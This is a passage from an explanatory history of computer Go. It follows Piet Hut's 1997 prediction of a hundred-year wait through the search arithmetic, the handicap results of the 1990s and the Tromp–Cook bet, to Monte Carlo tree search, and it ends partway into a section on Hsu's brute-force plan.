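# Piet Hut's 1997 guess that computers might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go

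## What Piet Hut said in 1997, and the arithmetic of searching Go

Go is a board game for two players that began in China more than two thousand years ago. Computers still played Go badly long after they had mastered chess. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years, or longer, to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than nineteen years later, and Hut agreed that his guess had been far off.

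In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games. On 29 July the Times ran an article by the science writer George Johnson on why computers would take much longer to master Go. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Hut told Johnson, "maybe even longer." He also said that a reasonably intelligent person who took up the game could beat every existing program within a few months, and that "you don't have to be a Kasparov." After AlphaGo's win, Johnson repeated both remarks in a follow-up article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted.

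Hut hedged his guess of a hundred years. "May be" allows for a shorter wait, "maybe even longer" sets no upper limit, and he gave no probability for either. He did not say which humans he meant, though so soon after Kasparov's defeat he presumably meant the best ones. His remark about beginners was easier to check because it described programs that people could already play against. Johnson quoted no further reasoning from Hut. Johnson's article does argue for a long wait, partly with arithmetic, but nothing links that arithmetic to Hut.

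Hut was a Go enthusiast rather than a Go programmer, but he knew a great deal about computing. He was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he simulated the motion of stars in dense clusters. Every star in a cluster pulls on every other, so a million stars make about half a trillion pairs, too many to recompute at each step. In 1986 Hut and Joshua Barnes published the Barnes–Hut algorithm, which treats each group of distant stars as a single mass, so that the work per star grows only with the logarithm of the number of stars. In a profile for a Japanese research institute, Hut counts it among the most widely used algorithms in the field.

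Hut also began a long-term collaboration on simulation software with Gerald Sussman of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Activities in 1985-1986*. In 1997, the year of his Go remark, he was simulating star clusters on GRAPE-4, a special-purpose machine in Tokyo that ranked among the fastest computers in the world, according to the institute's *Activities in 1996-1997*. He was also helping to plan a successor a thousand times faster. So Hut had seen firsthand how better algorithms and faster machines could make a hopeless calculation feasible.

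### Rules, ranks and handicaps

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. A stone never moves once placed, but the opponent can capture it. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a chain, and the opponent captures the chain and removes it from the board by filling every empty point next to it. The ko rule stops the players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

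As amateur Go players improve, their ranks count down from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, which ends at 9. Between amateurs, each rank of difference is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. A 3-dan player would give a 5-kyu player seven of them. The number of stones a program needs for an even game against a person also measures how far behind the program is.

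### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue relied mainly on brute-force search. It generated its own legal moves from the current position, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on up to some limit. The limit nearly always came long before the end of the game, so the machine judged unfinished positions with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number for how well one side stands. In chess, much of that number comes from adding up the values of the pieces still on the board, with corrections for factors like the safety of the king. The machine then worked backward from the limit, choosing the highest number on its own turns and assuming the opponent would choose the lowest.

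A program can skip much of this tree by using alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that never changes its final choice of move. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If the first reply it examines lets the opponent take its queen for nothing, the new move is worse than the first, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program rejects it without examining them.

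How much work alpha-beta pruning saves depends on luck and on how well the program guesses which moves to examine first. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs only one good reply to rule out each inferior move. The possibilities then multiply only at every second move, so the program examines about the square root of the full number of positions.

### Fourteen moves ahead

Johnson's article compared the two games at a depth of fourteen single moves, seven by each side. Programmers call a single move by one player a ply, a term the Times later corrected in the article. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average and a Go position about 200. Fourteen plies give 35<sup>14</sup> lines of play in chess, or about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, and 200<sup>14</sup> in Go, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>32</sup>. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, so without pruning,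 even the chess search would have taken it more than 600,000 years.

Pruning at its best halves the exponents. The chess search then covers 35<sup>7</sup> positions, about 64 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in a little over five minutes. The Go search covers 200<sup>7</sup>, about 13 thousand trillion, and the same machine would need about two years for a single move.

The Go search is about 200,000 times larger than the chess search. Computer speed would have to double 17.6 times to close that gap, which would take about 26 years if speed doubles every 18 months, as people commonly assumed. Even at two years per doubling, it would take 35 years, well short of a century.

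Two later estimates in the press were much higher. In 2002 Katie Hafner's New York Times article *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* quoted Michael Reiss, a London computer scientist who wrote a leading Go program. Reiss estimated that a computer would need about 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue could in chess in three seconds. In a 2006 Taipei Times article, Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, assumed that evaluating a position would be at best 100 times slower in Go than in chess and that each play would offer four times as many moves. He concluded that a chess-like approach would need 10<sup>27</sup> times the computing power. The newspaper printed this as "1,027", evidently because the superscript was lost. Only the larger number fits Myers's conclusion that such a machine might arrive in the 22nd century.

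Myers assumed a doubling every 18 months, and the table applies that rate to all three ratios. The waits for 1997 and 2002 are conversions of the printed figures, not forecasts by Johnson or Reiss.

| Estimate | Go search relative to chess | Doublings needed | Wait at 18 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's article, 1997 | 200,000 | 17.6 | 26 years |
| Reiss, in Hafner, 2002 | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 38 | 57 years |
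| Myers, in the Taipei Times, 2006 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 90 | 135 years |

The games did not change between 1997 and 2006, so the estimates must differ because of their assumptions. Reiss's ratio is close to what a 14-ply search without pruning gives, using 35 moves per position for chess and the 240 for Go mentioned in Hafner's article. He may have calculated it that way, but he did not show his working. Myers must have had a far deeper search in mind, because a factor of four per ply reaches his total only after about 41 plies. Perhaps he wanted the program to search an equal share of each game, since 41 plies is about a fifth of a 200-move Go game and 14 is a fifth of a 70-move chess game. For a 14-ply search with the best possible pruning, Myers's own inputs give a factor of 1.6 million and a wait of 31 years.

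Johnson's comparison assumes that Go programs could examine positions as fast as Deep Blue did, but real ones were much slower. David Fotland (1993) explained in *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go*, an account of his own Go program, that a chess program on a personal computer could examine 100,000 positions for each move, while his examined fewer than 100. Making up a thousandfold difference would take another ten doublings, or fifteen years. The figures for 2002 in Hafner's article imply a difference of more than ten thousandfold, which would take about twenty years to make up. Adding either to the original 26 years gives a wait of between 40 and 50 years.

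A computer that reached this point would only have matched Deep Blue's depth, which counts for less in Go than in chess. Fotland observed that a strong chess player might read ten moves ahead but strong Go players routinely read much deeper, because each stone changes the board so little that later positions are easy to picture. Even a beginner can follow 60 moves of a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture and the other keeps escaping by one step.

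The search arithmetic can produce a figure of a century, but only for a much deeper search than the one in Johnson's article. His case for a very long wait depended more on his claim that, to play even decently, a program would have to recognize "subtle, complex patterns" and draw on humanlike intuitive knowledge. Counting positions doesn't measure those abilities. Computing speed had a known growth rate that could be projected forward, but the ability to judge a Go position did not, so a guess of a hundred years for it was as hard to refute as to support.

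### Judging a position

A deep search depends on how accurately the program evaluates the positions it reaches. If the evaluation function is unreliable, searching more positions can even lead to worse moves, because a program that picks the highest score out of thousands will tend to pick positions that the function overrates. Hafner pointed out in 2002 that Go programs had trouble evaluating positions correctly as well as quickly, and that faster processors would therefore not be enough.

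In chess, a rough count of the pieces is a fairly good guide to who is winning, since a player who has lost a queen for nothing is nearly always losing. Go stones are all alike, and having more of them on the board means little. David Stern, a doctoral student at Cambridge who worked on computer Go with Microsoft, said in the Taipei Times article that a stone's value comes from its relationships with the stones around it.

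The most important of these relationships decide what players call life and death. If White has completely surrounded a group of black stones that encloses a single empty point, White can capture the whole group by playing there. If the group encloses two separate points, White can't capture it, because a white stone on either point would have no empty point beside it and would capture nothing while the other point was open. These enclosed points are called eyes, and a group with two of them is safe for the rest of the game. A group that cannot make two eyes, escape, or capture its attackers is dead. Neither player gains by using moves on dead stones, so they usually stay on the board until the end and look just like living ones.

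A program that confuses living and dead groups can badly misjudge the score. Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, scored every point of the board between +1 and −1 according to which side controlled it. If it took a dead group of twenty stones for a living one, its total was wrong by at least forty points, and it classed a lead of more than forty as "way ahead".

A program also can't settle the fate of each group separately. Two black groups with one eye each live if Black can connect them and otherwise die. That may depend on whether Black can capture the white stones separating them, which is another problem of the same type. Black might try to capture those stones in a ladder, but the ladder fails if a white stone is in its path on the far side of the board. A program therefore has to do a lot of searching just to evaluate one position, before comparing it with others.

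Fotland's answer was to put as much human knowledge as he could into his program, The Many Faces of Go. It was one of the strongest programs on sale, with an American rank of 13 kyu, and he wrote its roughly 30,000 lines of playing code alone and part time over ten years. The program evaluated a position in several passes. One part read ahead to see whether single chains could escape capture. Another graded the link between each pair of neighboring chains on a scale from "already cut" to "connected solidly". A third looked for eyes. Since an eye is often unfinished, the program stored three counts for each: how many eyes the area would yield if the program moved first, if the opponent moved first, and if the opponent moved twice in a row. It used all these results to work out how strong each group was. To estimate territory, it then gave every stone an influence over the empty points nearby,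 which was greater for stones in strong groups, decreased with distance, and was negative for dead stones.

This was slow, so the program could evaluate fewer than 100 positions per move. With about 200 legal moves available, it could not try each one even once. Fotland therefore had to tell it which moves to consider. He wrote some 200 rules for suggesting moves and entered a library of more than 36,000 moves from standard corner openings. He also drew up several hundred patterns, each covering an eight-by-eight-point area and including its own follow-up moves. He deliberately limited the suggestions to reasonable-looking moves, so that an error in the evaluation would be less likely to produce a terrible move. But if no rule or pattern suggested the right move, the program never considered it.

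Fotland also tried to have the program collect knowledge by itself. It replayed professional games, and whenever the professional chose a move it had not considered, it saved the surrounding pattern. This was much less useful than he expected. Many of the moves belonged to fights too large for an eight-by-eight window, and others were right because of sequences many moves deep, which the local pattern did not show.

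So the knowledge had to come from people, who could not always supply it. Fotland told Hafner that much of his early code was wrong because he was still a beginner at Go when he wrote it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said in the same article that good players can agree that a move is good without being able to explain why, or how they know. Fotland, who had by then worked on the problem for twenty years, thought that in the long run a strong program would have to learn from its own mistakes, and that "no one knows how to do that yet".

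## How well programs played in the 1990s, and what others forecast

Games from around 1997 offer a test of Hut's claim that a newcomer could beat every existing program within a few months, though the evidence is patchy. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats Fotland's warning that programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings. Most of what we know comes from exhibition and prize games in which the program received handicap stones.

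### Handicap games

From the late 1980s until about 2000, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan ran a yearly tournament for Go programs. The winning program then played for further prizes against three young opponents, usually trainee professionals about as strong as an amateur 6-dan. According to Nick Wedd's website, computer-go.info, a program that won two games out of three with 17 handicap stones earned 100,000 Taiwanese dollars. Smaller handicaps carried larger prizes, up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars (more than a million US dollars) for winning a best-of-seven match without a handicap.

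A program called Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. Handtalk, by the retired chemistry professor Chen Zhixing of Guangzhou, won at 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and at 11 stones in November 1997. No program ever won the next prize, for nine stones. The trainees won all nine games they played at that handicap in 1998, 1999 and 2000.

Between 1991 and 1997, the handicap fell by about one stone a year. At that rate, programs would have drawn level with the trainees in 2008 and with the best professionals, whom Wedd rates three stones higher, in about 2011. The three failures at nine stones soon broke this trend, but in July 1997 it implied a wait far shorter than a century.

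A program that needs 11 stones against 6-dan players is about 6 kyu if one stone is worth one rank. Wedd reached the same figure in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Chen reported in computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998), a background page for reporters, that Handtalk did even better in 1997, when it beat Saori Ishihara, a young girl then ranked 2 kyu, by 6.5 points without a handicap. Chen added that Ishihara was bad at reading life and death.

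Other games went much worse for the programs. In the last week of July 1997, Janice Kim, a professional 1-dan, played Handtalk at AAAI-97, an artificial intelligence conference in Providence, Rhode Island. Kim gave it 25 stones and still won, though "by only a few points", as Müller writes in *Computer Go Game Records*. The moves are lost because the organizer closed the program too quickly.

In August 1998 Martin Müller, a computer scientist and 6-dan amateur who wrote his own Go program, gave Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. The Many Faces of Go won the Ing tournament a few months later.

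Müller (2001), in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, explained how he beat the program. He began by scattering stones around the board to look for weaknesses, and the program defended well. He then used a confused ko fight to save one of his corner groups, and reduced the program's group there to a single eye. The program wasted moves trying to rescue that group and attacking his loose stones in the center. Later he killed another group, whose two eye areas looked safe but depended on each other. Müller thought most of the program's moves were reasonable. Its main fault was that it fought a stronger player on even terms, when slow, very safe moves would have kept more of its enormous lead.

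Jean-loup Gailly, only a 5-kyu amateur, had the strangest results. If Handtalk was really 6 kyu, he should have been able to give it about one stone. According to Müller's list, he gave it 14 stones and won by 117 points. By July 1998 he had also won while giving it 17, according to Wedd's table of results, or 20, according to the table's introduction.

The table below converts each handicap into a rank for the program, at one rank per stone. It counts a professional 1-dan as slightly stronger than an amateur 6-dan, as Wedd does.

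| Human player | Program | Stones given | Result | Rank implied for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishihara, 2 kyu, 1997 | Handtalk | 0 | Program won | 2 kyu or stronger |
| Three trainees, about 6 dan, 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | Program won two of three | About 6 kyu |
| Kim, professional 1-dan, 1997 | Handtalk | 25 | Kim won | Weaker than 20 kyu |
| Gailly, 5 kyu, 1998 | Handtalk | 17 | Gailly won | Weaker than 22 kyu |
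| Müller, 6 dan, 1998 | The Many Faces of Go | 29 | Müller won | Weaker than 24 kyu |

Unlike the trainees, Gailly had spent many games learning how to exploit Handtalk. Programs like Handtalk tended to repeat their mistakes, so a player who had found a blunder could steer the next game toward the same position. Wedd estimates that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more against it. The young players who lost to Handtalk in 1995 while giving it 13 stones had played it only once before. Gailly also used the retail version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for the prize.

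Practice is a less obvious explanation for the wins by Kim and Müller. They were much stronger players than Gailly, and Müller's account shows how a strong player could turn a few of a program's life-and-death errors into a win. The conversion from stones to ranks is also doubtful for such large handicaps. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* points out that few human players would accept 25 to 30 stones. There are therefore few human games at those handicaps for comparison. Wedd left handicaps of 18 stones or more out of his graph of program strength.

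Tournaments between programs did little to expose these weaknesses. Müller (2001) observed in *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* that by 2000 most of the top programs tended to surround territory quietly and avoid big fights. They could look quite competent against each other.

Whether Hut was right about newcomers therefore depends on how they spent their few months. Handtalk played at about 6 kyu against opponents who hardly knew it, and computer-go.info elsewhere puts the best programs of 1997 as high as 1 kyu. Few people become that strong in a few months. But a keen beginner might well reach 15 kyu in that time, and if practice against one program was worth nine stones, a 15-kyu player could have beaten a 6-kyu program. The beginner would have had to study each program to beat them all.

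### Other forecasts

Johnson later presented a century as the common view of the time. Apart from Hut's remark, his 1997 New York Times article, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, offers little support for this. He wrote there that the largest Ing prize might be "an impossible dream". The offer was to expire in 2000, and he wrote that programmers hoped the foundation would extend it "for another century or two", which sounds like a joke. Most of the other forecasts from the 1990s either covered only the next ten years or expected the wait to be much shorter than a century.

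In 1990 the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis and two colleagues forecast how well programs would play various games in 2000. Hsu (2015) reproduces their 1991 table in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*. They expected programs to match the world champion at chess and to beat most people at Go on a small 9-by-9 board. Full-size Go was the only game in their lowest class, amateur level. A similar forecast made in 2000 for 2010 again put full-size Go in that class. According to the page for reporters at the 1998 Ing tournament, programs had "little prospect" of beating the trainees without a handicap for at least about ten years. All three forecasts looked only about ten years ahead, so they are as compatible with a wait of twenty years as with one of a hundred.

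Since the mid-1990s, David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had been telling "anyone who would listen" that Go programs would reach world champion level around 2035, as he recalled in early 2016 in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. He had a good record of forecasting computer chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years, and he won. He later picked 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world champion.

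Levy expected such a long wait because Go has so many possible moves and because strong players could not explain their judgments, a problem McCarthy also pointed to. Levy reasoned that programmers could hardly make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from the experts. His argument assumes that a program can acquire such knowledge only if someone explains it. Even with that assumption, he expected a wait of about forty years, less than half of Hut's.

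Bettors on the Foresight Exchange, an online game in which people bet on future events, were more optimistic. They could bet on whether a computer would become the Go champion before 2020. On 20 August 1997, three weeks after Johnson's article, the odds stood at about 60%, according to Hal Finney (1997) in *Re: Computers and games*, a message to an internet mailing list. Finney took this to mean that the players did not expect a computer champion soon, but it also means that they thought one more likely than not before 2020.

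The same year, Darren Cook, a British programmer living in Japan, asked computer Go enthusiasts when a program would reach 1 dan (shodan) and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist and 1-kyu player, thought the answers about 1 dan were too optimistic and offered to bet that no program would beat him before 2011. So most respondents must have expected a 1-dan program well before then.

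The people in these groups were probably more hopeful than the average Go player. Cook's respondents wrote Go programs or followed them closely, and people who bet on future technology for fun tend to expect a lot of it. Johnson may have heard a gloomier view from players, but a century was not the common view among people who committed to a date or a price.

### The bet between Tromp and Cook

Tromp wondered whether people would still give such optimistic estimates with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that much that he would not lose a ten-game match to a program before 2011, and Cook accepted. Cook had an interest in the outcome. He wrote in a 1997 tournament entry that he had been working on a Go program for four years, full time since that May, and wanted it to reach 1 dan or above.

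Tromp and Cook settled the bet in London in the last days of December 2010, in a match of up to seven games with 90 minutes for each player plus overtime. According to computer-go.info, the original terms allowed any computer that Cook could bring to the playing site, which he took to mean the sort of equipment a serious hobbyist might have at home. Tromp thought a limit of $5,000 reasonable. They agreed that the program would run on a computer in the room for the first two games and that Cook could use a remote one after that.

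Cook was also free to choose the program. Zen, by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, was probably the strongest, but Ojima had said it would not take part, so Cook used The Many Faces of Go. By then Tromp had risen from 1 kyu to 2 dan, so he was a stronger player than when Cook made the bet. In a poll on the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of the 36 voters backed Tromp and seven backed the computer. Tromp won the bet by winning the first four games.

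In January 2012 John Tromp played a best-of-five rematch over the internet against the program Zen, which ran on a single computer with two six-core processors. Zen had reached 4 to 5 dan on the Go server KGS, according to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). It lost the first game despite having a big lead, then won the next three. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), by another player of about 1 dan, describes the result as shocking.

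A commentator from the website Go Game Guru wrote in the forum thread *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* that he had expected a match of several games to favor the human, who could learn the program's weaknesses. This approach had worked for Gailly against Handtalk but was harder against Zen, which chose its moves partly at random and so did not reliably repeat a mistake.

Tromp won his bet with little more than a year to spare, and he might have lost it if Zen had played in London. The enthusiasts of 1997 had expected programs to reach 1 dan too soon, but they were wrong by years rather than decades.

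### Backgammon and bridge

The organizers of AAAI-97, where Kim beat Handtalk, brought together leading programs for seven games. Peterson (1997) reported in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, written for Science News, that Handtalk was the farthest from championship level. Programs for two of the other games relied on something other than Deep Blue's deep search.

One was backgammon, a race between two sets of pieces in which dice decide how far each player can move. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had written TD-Gammon, which played against itself to train a neural network to estimate who was winning. The "TD" stands for temporal difference, the learning method. After a move, the program adjusts the network to bring its estimate for the old position closer to its estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it uses the actual result instead of a new estimate. Over many games, the results affect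 its estimates for earlier and earlier positions, so the program learns to judge them without a human expert. Several programs that learned in this way ranked among the top 20 backgammon players in the world.

Neural networks had generally not worked as well in games without chance, including chess, checkers and Go, as they had in backgammon. Tesauro thought the dice were part of the reason for TD-Gammon's success, because they forced it into all sorts of positions during training. Without dice, a program that plays itself can keep repeating similar games and learn little about anything else. The programmer Brian Sheppard told Peterson that even in backgammon, some situations never came up in self-play, and that human experts could bring them about on purpose.

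Go programmers knew about neural networks. The program NeuroGo had used them since 1996, and Michael Reiss, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the late 1990s, had a doctorate in the subject. But nobody had yet written a program that played Go nearly as well as TD-Gammon played backgammon.

The other game was bridge, in which players cannot see each other's cards. Matthew Ginsberg of the University of Oregon had written GIB, a program that dealt the other players a large number of possible hands from the cards it did not hold. It tested each possible play against these deals and chose the one that did best on average. "In a way, the simulations stand in for judgment," Ginsberg said. GIB could analyze a hand in about a second and a half.

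Go programs lacked judgment, but GIB's simulations addressed a different problem, hidden cards, by averaging over imaginary deals. In Go both players can see the whole board, so this method offered no obvious help.

In 2001 the French researchers Bouzy and Cazenave surveyed the field in *Computer Go*. They concluded that the methods that had succeeded in other games were useful to Go programs but could not produce a strong one, and that Go required new methods.

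## Monte Carlo search and the forecasts of 2001 to 2015

In 2001 Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta wrote, citing Müller, that Go would take "many decades" more work. He knew how quickly game programs could improve, because his own program, Chinook, had won the world checkers championship from human players. But Fotland had listed more than fifty major components that a strong Go program needed, few of them easy to write. Schaeffer compared them to links in a chain, since the weakest one would limit the whole program.

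The next few years seemed to prove him right. The British Go Association reports that in 2003 Reiss's program Go++ needed nine handicap stones to beat a 5-kyu amateur, which was no better than Handtalk's results in 1997. Processors kept doubling in speed about every two years, but according to computer-go.info this hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Doubling a hand-coded program's thinking time did not fill the gaps in its rules and patterns.

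In the same article, Schaeffer predicted a larger role for Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a value by averaging the results of many random trials. He described it as a method for games with chance or hidden information, such as bridge, where Ginsberg's program used it, but within five years it had transformed computer Go.

### Judging a move by random games

Bernd Brügmann had written a Monte Carlo Go program in 1993, but nobody took it seriously, as the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom recalls in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*. Around 2000, Bouzy, Cazenave and their colleague Bernard Helmstetter took up the idea in Paris.

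In its simplest form, the program tries a move, finishes the game with random moves for both sides, and records who won. This random game is called a playout. After thousands of playouts for each legal move, the program chooses the move that won most often.

Two random players are equally bad at Go, so the side with the better position still tends to win more often. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) adds that the average result of random games separates positions that are easy to win from those that require a player to find one difficult line. This is useful against real opponents, who also make mistakes.

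The simple method has two weaknesses. The first is that it needs a lot of computation. The error in a winning rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts, so an estimate good to one percentage point takes about 10,000 of them, according to Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*. With 200 legal moves, that makes two million playouts, most of them for bad moves.

The other weakness is that the imaginary opponent replies at random. If a move threatens to capture a large group and only one reply out of 200 saves it, a competent opponent will find that reply every time. A random opponent plays it immediately in only about one playout out of 200, so the threat looks excellent however many playouts the program runs.

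Monte Carlo tree search deals with both weaknesses by steering the playouts. The program stores a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. For each position, it records how many playouts have passed through it and how many of those each side won. It then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the tree, choosing for each player in turn, until it reaches a position it has not stored.
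2. **Expand.** It adds that position to the tree.
3. **Play out.** It finishes the game from there with random or partly random moves.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree, and forgets the moves of the playout.

In the example of the threatened group, the reply that saves the group soon builds a good record for the opponent. The program then selects that reply more and more often on the opponent's turn, which lowers the average for the original threat. The search finds the refutation without a programmed definition of a threatened group.

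### The UCT rule

The program still needs a definition of "most promising". If it always selected the move with the best average, it could abandon a good move forever after a few unlucky playouts. If it tried all moves equally, it would waste most of its time. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds has the same problem, and mathematicians had already studied good strategies for it.

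In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied one of these strategies to search trees. They called the result UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each position, the program selects the move with the highest value of

w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, and w is how many of those the player choosing the move has won. N is the total number of playouts for all available moves in the position, and ln is the natural logarithm. The programmer sets the constant c, and a larger c makes the program explore more. The first term is the move's average result. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the program has hardly tried the move.

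Suppose a program with c = 0.5 has run 100 playouts on three candidate moves. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, which gives these scores:

| Move | Wins / playouts | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 / 60 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| B | 15 / 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The program gives the next playout to C because C has had only ten, even though its average is lower than A's and no better than B's. If C loses its next two playouts, its score drops to 0.73 and the program returns to A. If C wins both, its score rises to 0.89 and the program keeps trying it.

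Because ln N keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected move slowly rises until the program tries it again. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with enough playouts, the estimates approach the correct values. Real programs have to stop long before that, and they then usually play the move with the most wins, not the one with the best average. Schaeffer, Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto explained in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2014) that 65,000 wins out of 100,000 are a safer bet than 7 out of 10.

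### Crazy Stone and MoGo

Coulom had developed his own form of tree search for his program Crazy Stone. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits him with introducing Monte Carlo tree search, and Kocsis and Szepesvári with introducing UCT. Instead of UCT's formula, Crazy Stone used one that gave more playouts to moves that were more likely to be better than the current favorite. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) reports that the program won the 9-by-9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad.

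Coulom also tested Crazy Stone on the small board against GNU Go, a free program of the older, hand-coded type. Crazy Stone won 25% of its games with four minutes per game, 32% with eight minutes and 36% with sixteen. It tended to lose because of ladders and other long sequences that GNU Go handled easily, and to win because it evaluated the whole board better. Coulom ran only 100 games at each setting, so the improvement could have been partly luck, but later experiments with other programs confirmed that Monte Carlo programs play better with more time.

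Even Coulom underestimated the method. He wrote that a search tree covering the whole board did not seem reasonable for 19-by-19 Go, and suggested searching over tactical goals instead. The next year MoGo, a French program that used UCT, won the Olympiad's 19-by-19 tournament.

Part of the improvement came from making the playouts less random. *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015) recounts how programmers soon found that favoring moves that fit common local patterns, such as rescuing stones about to be captured, made programs stronger. Human knowledge was still useful, but a mistake in it now only biased the playouts slightly and could not rule out a move altogether.

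Another improvement, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), got more information out of each playout. When a playout ends in a win, the program credits every point where it placed a stone, no matter when it played there. One playout therefore gives a rough hint about nearly half the points on the board. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that RAVE and a further extension made MoGo the first program to reach dan level on the 9-by-9 board.

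### What had changed since 1997

Playouts replaced a hand-written evaluation function. By the end of a playout, most dead stones have been captured, so the program can count what each player controls without first working out eyes and connections, as Fotland's program did.

The tree grows unevenly, which made the large number of possible moves less of an obstacle. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that UCT can look much deeper along promising lines than a search that examines every move to the same depth. In chess, though, UCT did worse than a shallow conventional search, even with a good evaluation function. Go programs needed a different kind of search from Deep Blue's, which could not be accounted for in estimates of how long it would take to scale up Deep Blue's search.

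Faster computers now helped as well, since programmers could spread the playouts over many processors. Katja Grace collected experiments on this in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a study of how quickly software improves. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power in about 65% of games. Each further doubling of computing power brought a smaller gain.

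### The record from 2008 to 2015

The table below converts results into ranks the same way as for the games of the 1990s. Wedd counts three professional grades as one stone, which makes a professional 9-dan equal to an amateur 9-dan.

| Program and year | Opponent | Stones given to program | Result | Rank implied for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGo, 2008 | Professional 8-dan | 9 | Program won | About 1 kyu or stronger |
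| Zen, 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9-dan | 4 | Program won | 5 dan or stronger |
| Crazy Stone, 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, professional 9-dan | 4 | Program won | 5 dan or stronger |
| Crazy Stone, 2014 | Franz-Jozef Dickhut, amateur 6-dan | 0 | Program lost 3–1 | Below 6 dan |
| Zen, 2015 | Dickhut | 0 | Program lost 3–1 | Below 6 dan |

MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer, and its opponent put its strength at 2 or 3 dan, higher than the handicap implies. Crazy Stone played about 360 million random games during its win over Ishida, according to a New Yorker article quoted in the blog post *Notch one more for computers*. Ishida, nicknamed "the Computer" for his precise style, called the program a genius. But these were exhibition games, and the British Go Association doubts that the professionals always took them seriously.

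Ratings from the Go server KGS are better evidence because they are based on many games against many people. Zen's rating there rose from about 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. In *Is Go the Next Human Bastion to Crumble?*, Dap Hartmann (2011) found that only seven players in France and sixteen in Germany ranked higher than 5 dan. He concluded that Zen should reach professional level "within a few years" if it kept improving at the same rate.

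### One stone a year

Grace found that programs improved by roughly one stone a year in several sets of data, including the Ing challenges of the 1990s, Zen's ratings, and a list of when various programs first held each rank on KGS. The long-run average was lower, at two-thirds of a stone a year. Handtalk was about 6 kyu in 1997 and Zen was 5 dan in 2012, a gain of ten ranks in fifteen years. Programs gained about half of those ranks after 2008.

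In 2012 a 5-dan program was about four stones weaker than the best professionals. It would catch up in 2016 if it gained one stone a year, or in 2018 at the slower long-run rate. Uncertainty of a stone or two in the ratings could move either date by a couple of years, but not by decades, while 85 of Hut's hundred years remained.

Some people did this simple calculation. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early.

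The agreement with the actual date is partly luck. After 2012 the programs that had set the trend fell behind it. They still took a four-stone handicap against top professionals in 2014, and Zen did no better against Dickhut in 2015 than Crazy Stone had a year earlier. Extending the trend from those results would have suggested that programs would catch up in about 2018 or 2019. AlphaGo arrived sooner because DeepMind added neural networks, a large team and far more computing power.

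### Hsu's plan for brute force

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. He wanted it to use brute force, and had started a student project at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing to test this approach.

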